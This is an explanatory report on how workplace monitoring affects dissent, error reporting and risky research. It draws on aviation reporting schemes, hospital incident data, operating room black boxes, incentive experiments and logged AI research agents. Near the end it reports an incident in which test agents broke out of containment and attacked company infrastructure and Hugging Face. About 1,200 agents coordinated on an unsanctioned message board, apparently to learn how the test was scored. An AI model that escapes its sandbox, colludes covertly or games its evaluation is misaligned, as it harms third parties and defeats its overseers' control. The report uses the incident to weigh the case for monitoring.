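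How an employer introduces monitoring seems to affect how workers react to it. In Ravid's analysis, workers who understood how their employer monitored them and what it did with the data were more satisfied and felt more fairly treated than workers who were told little. This agrees with the call centre experiment, in which the stated purpose of the monitoring changed people's reactions. However, an explanation could also increase a chilling effect, because a worker who learns that software reads every message may appreciate the honesty and still decide to write nothing critical.

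### Where monitoring helped

Monitoring works best where the employer wants one specific thing and can measure it. An Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero after giving workers headbands that tracked their brainwaves, Scientific American reports. Being monitored for drowsiness gives workers little reason to stop criticising the company, unless managers start using the data for something else.

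Monitoring one aspect of work can make others worse. In a 2020 study, truck drivers under electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, perhaps because they hurried to finish in time. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment with students hired to identify euro coins, monitoring improved the quality of work only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made the students much less punctual regardless of the penalties. It had no effect on theft, and about 10% of the students stole.

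The best evidence that monitoring raises productivity comes from Upwork, a website for freelancers. In a 2024 study, the productivity of top-performing remote workers fell by nearly 20% after they received permission, without explanation, to turn off the monitoring software. But it didn't fall among top performers who were told that their impressive work had earned them this freedom. The software apparently helped productivity, but an appreciative message could replace it, at least for people who were already doing well. The researchers concluded that companies might gain more by spending on good managers than on monitoring software.

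### Few studies count ideas or objections

Researchers know a fair amount about how monitoring affects performance, stress and job satisfaction, less about how it affects cheating, and much less about how it affects dissent and experimentation. None of these experiments varied how closely an employer watched its staff and then counted how often the staff disagreed with a manager. Schlund and Zitek's experiment came closest, but its participants were students complaining to researchers who had no power over their careers.

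Even Bernstein's evidence on experimentation is less direct than it appears. The experiment measured output, and the 16 innovations came from notes taken behind the curtain, with no matching count from the other lines. The claim that curtained workers experimented more therefore rests on what the students saw and what workers told them. This is believable because the students had seen both conditions and could name specific changes, but nobody has measured the difference.

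Performance figures can't fill this gap, because an employee who follows a bad procedure without comment may have an excellent record, while the harm from that silence falls on colleagues or customers months later. The harm could be large. Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, cite research on 30,000 US manufacturers in which giving workers a say was associated with a 16% rise in productivity surplus, although well-run companies may be more likely to listen to their staff.

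Tamme and Levin have proposed an experiment that would randomly assign about 2,000 management consultants to one of three conditions: no organised way of giving their views, surveys with a human coach, or a weekly conversation with an AI agent. Over three to six months, they would count each consultant's suggestions, separating new ideas from concerns about harmful practices.

This would be a better measure of dissent than any in the existing experiments. But it would test an AI that asks people for their opinions, which is very different from one that reads their messages. Tamme and Levin note that employees may see even this kind of listening as surveillance. To test the effect on performance, the researchers would also have to link each consultant's responses to their job ratings, and consultants who know this may choose their words more carefully.

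## Error reporting in aviation and hospitals

Airlines and hospitals need their staff to report mistakes that managers would otherwise never hear about. Both have collected such reports for decades, and both now automatically record much of what staff do, so they are the best places to study whether people keep admitting errors when closely monitored. The evidence is hard to interpret, though, because a fall in reports can mean that staff are making fewer mistakes or admitting fewer.

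### Better-led units with more errors

Amy Edmondson came across this problem by accident in a study published in 1996. Trained investigators spent six months looking for medication errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. They checked charts and visited the units every day, and staff could also send them confidential written reports. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the study, the rate of errors that harmed or could have harmed patients ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

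Edmondson found more errors in units with good leadership and teamwork, though she had expected fewer. The error rate correlated with how highly staff rated their nurse manager's coaching (0.74) and their unit's performance (0.76). The relationship grew slightly stronger after she adjusted for how ill patients were, so sicker patients didn't explain it.

The more likely explanation is that people in the better-led units hid fewer mistakes. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with good coaching. For errors that also appeared in the charts, where staff had less chance to hide them, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, observed each unit and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception.

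Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes both punitive and more open units within the same hospital. In the punitive units, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse said she had felt like a badly behaved two-year-old after making a mistake. In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own errors. A hospital-wide promise not to punish mistakes may therefore matter less than the manager on the ward.

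The study covered only eight units, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. A direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which also fell short of significance. Edmondson accepted that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected.

Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, later studied 78 nursing units and found fewer reported medication errors in units that combined careful safety practices with trusted managers. This finding is compatible with the earlier one if good leadership makes people both more careful, which lowers the number of reports, and more honest, which raises it.

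The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a count of reports can mislead. A hospital introduces AI monitoring, and its staff become more careful but also more afraid.

| | Before monitoring | After monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 80 |
| Share that staff report | 60% | 30% |
| Reports | 60 | 24 |
| Errors that nobody reports | 40 | 56 |

Reports fall by 60%, from 60 to 24, although errors fall by only 20%, from 100 to 80. A manager who assumes that staff still report 60% of errors would conclude that they made 40, half the true number. The hospital is safer, but it now learns of fewer than half as many errors as before. If the monitoring had instead made staff more willing to report, and they had reported 90% of the 80 errors, the hospital would have received 72 reports and looked more dangerous than at the start.

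### NASA's reporting system

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots have good reason not to report their mistakes to it. After setting up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, to receive and analyse the reports. Anyone can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics.

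According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff first look for reports of crimes, which they refer to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents, which go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA. The names stay on those reports. For all other reports, the staff can contact the reporter with questions, and they stamp the strip with the date and return it without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.

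Because NASA has the reporter's name for a short time, it can ask why something happened, which it could not do with an anonymous letter. The arrangement depends on reporters trusting NASA to return the strip and not keep the name. The FAA promises not to ask for identities and NASA promises not to release them. In 2021 the FAA wrote that nobody had breached this confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA (2021) has proposed applying the model to other fields.

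The stamped strip can also protect the reporter from punishment. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, such as radar, it may still investigate, as AOPA's *NASA Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, warns. But even if it finds that the pilot broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified.
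- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned about it.

On the deterrence account, monitoring can encourage reports because of this waiver. Suppose a suspension is a loss of 100 units to a pilot, and the time and embarrassment of writing a report are a loss of 5. If the FAA has a 2% chance of finding out without the report, the expected loss from not reporting is 2, so the report isn't worth writing. If better radar raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is 20, and a pilot who qualifies for the waiver is better off writing the report.

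Pilots are unlikely to need the waiver for mistakes that no sensor could detect, so they have the least incentive to report them, and those reports depend on goodwill. The waiver also protects people only from the FAA. AOPA passes on NASA's advice not to save a completed report on a shared computer, such as a company's. An employer that used AI to search staff files could find a copy with the author's name on it, however carefully NASA handled the original.

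### Flight data and voice recordings

Airlines also collect data from their aircraft on ordinary flights. They can use it to find, for example, that one type of aircraft tends to descend too fast towards a particular airport, and then change the training or the procedure before a crash. In the United States these programmes are called flight operational quality assurance.

Airlines and pilots' associations supported the idea but said they would not keep taking part voluntarily unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations. Congress told the FAA to do so in 2000, and the agency issued the rule *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). The rule bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline must follow an approved plan, correct the problems it finds and tell the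 FAA about each correction. The airline keeps the data on individual flights but must send the FAA statistics that combine many flights.

The rule also addresses the fear that protection will disappear later. The FAA can withdraw its approval from an airline that ignores safety problems, but the airline then loses protection only for data it collects after the withdrawal. If a pilot flies badly in March and the FAA withdraws approval in June, the March data stays protected. Employees whose company keeps ten years of searchable email rarely have a comparable guarantee.

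The FAA rule restrains the regulator, not the employer. American airlines and pilots' unions usually cover discipline in their own agreements. These often allow only a "gatekeeper", typically a pilot from the union, to link the data to a particular crew. The gatekeeper can ask the pilots what happened without giving their names to management. A pilot at an airline without such an agreement has much less protection.

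Cockpit voice recordings are more sensitive because they capture conversation as well as flying. American regulations forbid the FAA to use them for fines or action against a pilot's licence. Federal law also forbids the NTSB to publish the audio, though after an accident the board releases the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. Older recorders keep only the last two hours or less, while the newest keep 25. Longer recordings help investigators, but they also contain many more hours of ordinary talk, which makes the limits on use more important.

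### Just culture

Protection for honest mistakes needs limits, or people could use it to excuse anything. The compromise is usually called "just culture", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* defines in law. Under this definition, organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but they don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

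The regulation requires people in aviation to report certain kinds of incident and lets them report others voluntarily. Unlike the FAA's flight data rule, it binds employers as well as governments, so an airline may not penalise staff for what they report. Imibo's *European Union Regulations* reproduces the two exceptions, which are wilful misconduct and a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, when this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

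A mechanic who misreads a measurement at the end of a night shift is on the safe side of this line, while one who signs for an inspection that never took place is not. A mechanic who skips a step that seems pointless because everyone on the shift skips it is harder to judge. The mechanic is deliberately breaking the rules, like the workers who hid their methods in the Chinese phone factory, but the airline needs to hear about it because either the step matters or the procedure is wrong. Schauer's argument about blurred edges applies here, because a mechanic who isn't sure how a manager will classify the act has a reason to say nothing.

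Monitoring makes these judgements more common because it reveals routine departures from procedure that nobody would have reported. A camera can show that the mechanic skipped the step, but it is much worse at showing whether the reason was negligence, habit or a sensible response to a bad instruction.

A European Commission review five years after the regulation took effect found that people were submitting more reports and that the reports were more complete and of better quality. It also found difficulties in applying the just culture provisions. Reporting would increase if staff had become less afraid, but a legal duty to report would also increase it, so the review is only modest evidence that protection works.

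Generous protection can also shield misconduct. In 2008 the FAA started the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, a separate voluntary scheme in which controllers could report errors without punishment. AIN's *ATC Safety Program Comes Under Scrutiny* (2012) describes an audit that found the review committees had accepted reports from controllers caught sleeping or watching a video player on duty. The programme was meant for operational errors, and controllers who used it to cover misconduct gave its critics a good argument against it. But controller fatigue is a safety problem that the FAA needs to know about, so excluding every report that mentions sleep would be a mistake.

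### Hospital reports and their legal protection

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals a related protection. A hospital can send error reports and analyses to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them. Lawyers can't obtain this material for a malpractice suit, and licensing boards can't use it to discipline a doctor. A criminal court can use it only after a judge has reviewed it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, is important to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

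The Act also bars hospitals from firing people, denying them promotion or giving them a bad licensing evaluation because they reported something in good faith. People who suffer this retaliation can sue for reinstatement and back pay. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material that identifies a provider faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

But the protection does not cover medical records, other original records or anything the hospital collects separately from its safety reporting system, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organisation. For instance, a lawyer may be unable to obtain a nurse's written account of a wrong dose but can still obtain the pump's electronic log. As hospitals record more automatically, a growing share of the evidence about each mistake will fall outside the Act.

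The Act protects a nurse from punishment for reporting an error but, unlike the aviation program, does not waive punishment for the error itself. A pilot who knows that radar has recorded a mistake may avoid punishment by reporting it, while a nurse who knows that the pump has recorded one may gain nothing. More monitoring therefore gives pilots a stronger reason to report than it gives nurses.

Hospital staff report few of the events that harm patients. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined harm to patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. It estimated that the hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14% of the harmful events. Administrators said that staff did not consider 61% of the events reportable.

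The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018, this time also counting events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of 266 harmful events and captured 94 (35%). The inspector general could not tell what had happened with the rest. Medical record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%, so most of the improvement since 2008 may have come from better surveillance rather than from staff being more willing to report errors.

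These figures suggest that fear does not explain most silence in hospitals. Hospitals attributed 46% of the events they missed to staff not considering them harm, and another 18% to the hospital not normally recording such events. A clearer definition of harm would probably do more to get these events reported than a promise of immunity. But these are the hospitals' own explanations, and a frightened employee might also tell a manager that an event didn't seem to count.

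Hospitals also did little with the events they knew about. The inspector general had enough information on 48 of the captured events, and hospitals had investigated only 17 of those. Eleven of the investigations led to changes, such as training or closer monitoring. A nurse who has filed several reports without any result has a good reason to stop, and the drop in reports would look like a chilling effect in the statistics even though fear didn't cause it.

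### Cameras in the operating room

Some hospitals have begun recording everything that happens during surgery. The best-known system is the operating room black box, developed by the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov's company. It uses AI to analyse data from cameras, ceiling microphones and anaesthesia monitors. MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us* reported in 2024 that nearly 40 institutions in the United States, Canada and Western Europe were using it.

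Grantcharov realised early that surgeons would accept the system only if it protected them from repercussions. An algorithm blurs faces and distorts voices, and the system deletes recordings within 30 days. But until then administrators can see the room number, the time of the operation and the patient's record number, which is enough to work out who was there. A senior surgeon at Duke University Hospital said that this left people feeling that Big Brother was watching.

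Many doctors and nurses boycotted the black boxes. At one hospital, people unplugged cameras or turned them round, and some staff refused to work in the rooms that had them. Surgeons there took up to six months to get used to the system. Staff became more accepting after managers explained to them individually how it removed identities and deleted recordings. This fits the finding that workers are more satisfied when they understand how their employer monitors them, but the staff may just have got used to the cameras. The newsletter doesn't mention whether they reported more or fewer errors.

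*Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues, 2026), a French survey of 699 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses, is the largest of the recent staff surveys.

| Opinion about recording in operating rooms | Surgical staff | Anaesthesia staff |
|---|---|---|
| It would improve education and training | 86.9% | 75.4% |
| It would increase stress | 78.5% | 81.5% |
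| Superiors would use it for surveillance and control | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Others could use the data against staff | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| It would reduce autonomy | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Mistrustful about working in such a room | 53.6% | 62.7% |

Most staff expected both benefits and harm. Nearly all wanted clear rules on data ownership and use, and 53% of surgical staff thought precautions could avoid the risks, compared with 38% of anaesthesia staff. But only 77 of the 699 respondents (11%) had personal experience of the technology, so the answers mostly reflect expectations. Only a minority of those who opened the questionnaire finished it, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to do so.

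Of the 132 patients who answered, 85% supported recording, and 77% thought it would make professionals more accountable. Among those who had suffered complications, 70% wanted to be able to use recordings as legal evidence, compared with 47% of the others. That wish is reasonable, but it conflicts directly with the protections staff want before they will accept the cameras. Flight data programmes avoid some of this conflict because passengers rarely have a private dispute with a pilot over an ordinary flight.

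Canadian nurses were somewhat more positive. Nippak, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, surveyed all 50 nurses in one hospital unit, 88% of whom had never used the system. 58% thought it would improve the safety culture and 28% disagreed. They were almost evenly divided on whether it would improve communication. Only nine wrote comments. One thought managers could use the black box to punish people, and another expected nurses to become anxious and distracted, which might harm patients. A nursing colleague recruited participants at team meetings, so some nurses may have withheld objections.

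Recording may work better when the team itself discusses the results. *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room* describes 35 keyhole operations after which the staff reviewed a performance report together. *The OR black box in urology* cites near-universal support from teams for this kind of debriefing. In these discussions, people can explain what they did, and colleagues rather than managers are the first to learn about a mistake.

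Evidence that black boxes improve surgery is still limited. Slosse and colleagues cite a study by Jung and others that found fewer technical errors and communication failures after a year of use, but as of 2024 no large, peer-reviewed study had shown fewer complications or deaths. Duke has used its data to check whether patients get antibiotics on time and to reduce the time that operating rooms stand empty, which has more to do with efficiency than safety. A hospital that gradually extends the use of its recordings in this way risks losing the trust that made staff accept them.

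### Whether detection can replace reports

Automatic detection finds more mistakes than voluntary reporting, which may make asking people to report their own seem unnecessary. *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records* notes that voluntary reports cover only about 2% to 8% of harmful events. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* found that computerised methods and direct surveillance by staff can detect up to eight times as many events as voluntary reporting. In their first year, operating room black boxes found a median of 20 errors per operation, more than any surgical team would report by hand after every case.

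Automatic detection also helps where people hide problems. Federal auditors urged the FAA to install it sooner at a Dallas radar facility where staff had persistently failed to report their own errors. A good sensor is better than a count of reports for estimating how often something goes wrong, because its results don't depend on how afraid people are to report.

Sensors are much worse at showing why something went wrong. A log can show that a nurse gave the wrong drug, but not that two bottles looked alike, that an alarm had been sounding all night or that the nurse was afraid to question the doctor. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records* points out that record reviewers often can't get more information from the people involved. Hospital administrators know that their incident reports are incomplete but still rely on them, mainly because they value what staff write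 about the events.

According to *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays*, staff often don't document errors and near misses because they correct them before the patient is harmed. A camera can catch some of these, such as a surgeon reaching for the wrong instrument and stopping, but it can't record a surgeon almost deciding to operate on the wrong side. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* also found that the two methods tend to catch different things, with voluntary reports mostly picking up hidden weaknesses and minor harm and often missing more serious events.

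Adding detection can hide a loss of reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff make 100 errors and report 60. The hospital then installs software that detects half of all errors, and the staff, who now feel watched, report only 30. If the software is equally likely to detect an error whether or not somebody reports it, the hospital will know about 65 errors:

100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 65

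The hospital now has first-hand accounts of only 30 errors, down from 60, even though it appears to be learning about slightly more errors overall. The other 35 are log entries that somebody has to investigate, and hospitals investigated only about a third of the events in the inspector general's sample.

No published study appears to have compared how many errors staff voluntarily reported before and after their employer introduced AI monitoring or operating room recording. The surveys measure fear and trust, and the studies of operating room black boxes count errors or measure satisfaction. A hospital could fill this gap fairly easily by introducing the recorders in some rooms before others and comparing the number of reports from each, especially reports of near misses that the recorders could not have detected.

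The closest case is American air traffic control, where the FAA introduced protected reporting and automatic detection around the same time. Reported operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft get too close together, rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed most of this to better reporting. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), a federal audit, partly disputed this, and the transportation department's inspector general told Congress that nobody knew the reason for the increase.

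The most serious errors, in which aircraft barely avoided a collision, are the hardest to conceal, so they offer a rough check. They rose from 37 to 43, or 16%, in the same year, and then to 55 in 2011. If they are a fair guide to the rest, controllers may have been making somewhat more mistakes, but most of the first year's jump came from the FAA learning of more of them. But an increase from 37 to 43 could easily be chance, and the figures don't show how much of the extra reporting came from the new software and how much from controllers being less afraid to report.

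## Unconventional research in funded science and AI labs

Unconventional research usually fails even when skilled people do it, unlike giving medication, which nurses usually get right. Whether recording those failures discourages people from trying depends a good deal on how employers and funders respond to them. Economists have studied this in some detail, but mostly without asking how closely anyone was monitoring the work.

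### Why early failure needs protection

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employee who works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The employee can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do no real work. The employer sees the successes and failures but not which option the employee chose.

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher works for two years. The familiar method succeeds half the time. There is a 35% chance that the new idea is good, in which case it succeeds every year, and otherwise it never does. A researcher who sticks with the familiar method can expect 0.5 successes a year, or 1 in total. A researcher who tries the new idea, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the old method can expect

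0.35 + (0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5) = 1.025

The new idea is expected to do worse in the first year but better over two years, because the researcher learns from trying it. With a third year, the totals would be 1.7 for the new idea and 1.5 for the alternative. It makes sense to tolerate more early failure when people have longer to use what they learn.

The researcher's own choice depends on the pay scheme.

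| Pay scheme | Expected pay, familiar method | Expected pay, new idea |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for each success | $100 | $102.50 |
| $100 for each success, dismissal after a failure in year one | $75 | $70 |
| $200 for a success in year two, nothing for year one | $100 | $135 |

Under the plain bonus, the new idea is worth an extra $2.50, which wouldn't cover much extra effort. The threat of dismissal makes the familiar method the better choice. Paying only for the second year costs the employer nothing extra if the researcher uses the familiar method, and it makes the new idea clearly more attractive.

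Manso also finds that an employer may do best by paying people for failing. The employer wants to reward the result that best distinguishes people who tried the new idea from those who didn't. In the example, a researcher who tries it is 1.3 times as likely to fail in the first year (65% against 50%) and 1.4 times as likely to succeed in both years (35% against 25%), so two successes are better evidence that someone tried it. If the idea had only a 30% chance of being good, the ratios would be 1.4 for an early failure and 1.2 for two successes, and an early failure would be better evidence. But paying for failure also rewards people who do nothing, so the employer has to combine it with a large reward for later success.

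This works only if the employer can commit to it in advance. An employer who renegotiates every year will be tempted to pay for last year's results, and under some conditions in the model, no series of short contracts gets anyone to try the new method. Researchers also need feedback so they can drop ideas that have failed.

A promise to tolerate failure can also be ineffective because people don't rely on it. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader said they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank, and too many failures would have hurt that effort, though the team may also have been good at picking ideas.

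### A lemonade stand with five pay schemes

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on people running a computerised lemonade stand. Over 20 rounds, each participant chose a location, a price, a colour, and the amounts of lemon and sugar, which gave more than six million possible combinations. A letter from the previous manager recommended selling strong, expensive green lemonade in the business district and said the manager had never tried selling anywhere else. The best strategy was to sell sweet, cheap pink lemonade at the school. Anyone who moved to the school but kept most of the old recipe did badly, so finding the best strategy usually meant losing money for a while.

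The experiment randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. Some received a fixed wage, some received half of all their profits, and some received half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. Two more groups also received half of their profits from the last ten rounds, but the experiment would end early for anyone who earned less than 800 units of the game's currency in the first ten. In one of these two groups, participants whose experiment ended early would receive 250 units as severance pay.

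| Pay scheme | Early choices away from the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Share of later profits | 82% | 80% |
| Share of later profits, threat of early end | 47% | 45% |
| Same threat, with severance pay | 59% | 65% |

People paid a share of their later profits explored the most and also earned the most per round, with an average of 111 units, against 102 for those on a fixed wage and 96 for those paid a share of all profits. Tolerating failure was not enough by itself. People on the fixed wage lost no pay when they failed, but they had no reason to concentrate. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the two profit-sharing groups, and kept worse notes.

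The threat of an early end undid nearly all the benefit. Participants could easily reach 800 units by following the old manager's advice, so the threat affected almost only people who tried something else. Several participants said afterwards that it had forced them to stay in the business district.

The case for severance pay is weaker than it looks in the table. The last column leaves out people whose experiment ended early, who made up 18% of the group without severance pay and 27% of the group with it. When Ederer and Manso instead compared where everyone was selling after ten rounds, the threat still did harm, but the advantage of severance pay was no longer statistically significant.

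The 379 participants also had very little at stake. They earned about $24 for an hour's work, and a failed recipe could not damage anyone's reputation. Researchers at universities in Shanghai and Singapore have registered a study that repeats the three basic pay schemes. The registry lists the study, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, as ongoing.

### Howard Hughes and NIH scientists

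Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect in real careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports biomedical scientists for five years at a time and usually renews at least once. It lets them change direction, and it gives those who lose funding time to wind down their work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gives shorter grants for specified projects and is much less forgiving at renewal.

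Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on ordinary grants. They used prize-winners because the institute picks outstanding scientists, and comparing those with scientists in general would prove little. They gave more weight to prize-winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the institute's scientists, then compared how much each group's work changed after the appointments.

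The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least successful work from before the appointment. The keywords describing their papers were newer and changed more from their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited the papers.

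The flops help to answer the objection that Howard Hughes chose rising stars who would have done better anyway, since rising stars should have more hits and fewer flops. But total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The scientists may have taken more risks, or they may simply have written more papers of every kind. The change in keywords is better evidence that they moved into new areas.

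The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gave its scientists money and prestige, both of which help people publish. Nintil, a blog that reviews research on science funding, calls the reported effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. Both Nintil and Azoulay doubt that the approach would work far beyond the small elite that the institute supports. A funder that gave every scientist five years of freedom would presumably end up with more idle scientists than the institute does.

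### Punishing failure and watching it

These studies mostly vary how failure is punished, not how closely people are watched. In the lemonade experiment, the software recorded every choice under every pay scheme, and people who knew that early failures would cost them nothing still left the business district in 82% of early rounds. A complete record evidently doesn't stop exploration by itself, at least when the only people who see it are strangers running an experiment. In the Howard Hughes comparison, scrutiny did differ somewhat, because NIH scientists had to account for themselves more often and against more specific promises. But the funders also treated failure differently, so nobody can say how much the difference in scrutiny contributed.

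Still, monitoring can make early punishment possible. In the table of the researcher's pay, the employer can dismiss someone after the first year because it knows how that year went. If it saw the results only after two years, it would have no early failure to punish. Once the employer can look every day, the researcher has to rely on its promise not to act too soon, and such promises are hard to keep. Even quarterly reporting to investors can discourage worthwhile projects. Manso cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would pass up a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast.

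Monitoring is likely to discourage unconventional research, much as punishment does, when the people who see early failures also decide on pay, promotion or computing budgets. The effect is likely to be stronger when they keep the records for years.

Monitoring could also have the opposite effect. The employer in Manso's model has to pay for results because it can't see what the employee did, so someone who tried a clever idea that failed looks the same as someone who did nothing. An employer that can see the work well can reward the attempt, and Manso finds that it should rely more on such rewards as its view improves. An employer that could tell failed attempts from idleness could dismiss only the idle employees, which would remove the incentive to play safe in the second row of the table.

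Records could also replace frequent performance reviews. If a funder could consult a laboratory's notebooks when it had a reason to, it might stop demanding a yearly list of results, and the laboratory's scientists would then be judged less often. This works only if the funder drops the reviews, because otherwise the scientists would have to satisfy both the reviews and the notebook checks.

The harder problem is recognising a good failure. Manso cites an argument by the economist Canice Prendergast that in uncertain fields, employers often pay for results because they can't judge the available projects. Software that scores research by its resemblance to past successes would be especially bad at assessing ideas unlike them. By contrast, managers at the Chinese phone factory saw the output of the workers behind the curtain but not their early attempts.

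Direct evidence on researchers under scrutiny is scarce, and the closest study concerns a political episode rather than electronic monitoring. In 2003 the NIH received, through Congress, a conservative group's list of NIH grants it objected to, many for research on sexual behaviour or HIV. The sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed 82 of the scientists whose grants were listed for *The Chilling Effect* (2008). About half said they now kept controversial words out of their grant applications, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. Around a tenth said the affair had made them more determined to carry on.

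The scientists who changed their wording may have lost only a searchable title, but those who dropped topics fit the definition of a chilling effect. Kempner relied on scientists' self-reports and had no comparison group, so the fractions are rough. The list singled out these scientists' projects, so routine logging of everyone's work should frighten people less, unless they expect it to produce a similar list.

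### Research through logged agents

AI companies now have far more detailed records of research than any funder ever had. Much of the work passes through AI agents, which write code, run experiments and check the results on a researcher's instructions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching over training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

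The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. At those rates, agents are the ordinary way of doing research there, and a researcher who avoided them to keep an idea off the record would lose a lot of help.

A researcher's session with an AI agent contains what they asked for, including ideas that looked silly an hour later, while a notebook contains only what they decided to write down. The session may show unconventional research, such as a week spent on an approach their manager had rejected. It may also show what could be the beginning of dissent, such as a request to check whether a published safety result holds.

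The records also show how much each failure cost. An afternoon spent thinking about a strange idea used to cost the company only salary it would have paid anyway. If the researcher uses a team of agents, the company also gets a bill for them, and a manager can sort these bills by size. A researcher at the median would use about $48,000 worth of AI in 20 working days, which is a lot of spending to justify if the work produced nothing.

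But agents also reduce the time people lose when an idea fails, which should encourage exploration. If a researcher can hand over an unlikely idea and see the result the same day, it is worth trying ideas that would never have justified a week's work. The agents' unreliability also gives researchers some protection from blame. A researcher who gives them ten tasks of two to four hours can expect five or six to remain unfinished without help, however good the ideas are. Anyone who remembers this when reading a log full of failures will conclude little from it about the researcher.

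### The security case for keeping records

OpenAI has a strong reason to watch its agents. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking abilities, agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test them fully, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

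After an investigation, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Investigators could hardly have worked out how many agents took part, or why, without detailed records of what the agents did. A company that had deleted those records to protect its staff's privacy would have known little more than that somebody had broken into Hugging Face.

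The incident happened in a test, but agents that help with ordinary research also need access to code, data and computers, and a mistake or deliberate breach there could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore lists close monitoring of models' behaviour among the precautions for internal use. The company reviews its employees' sessions with coding agents, and those sessions include the employees' requests.

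This is a much better justification than most employers have for recording their staff. The danger has already led to a break-in at another company, and researchers have as much reason as anyone to want to know when an agent ignores their instructions. If they knew that somebody would notice an agent going wrong, some of them might run experiments that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Judging the agent without judging the researcher

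Monitoring AI systems is different from judging the people who use them, but both use the same records. Removing the researcher's words from a session would make the review useless, because a reviewer can't evaluate an agent without knowing what somebody asked it to do. An agent that deletes a folder of results has done its job if a researcher told it to, but if nobody did, the company may have a serious problem.

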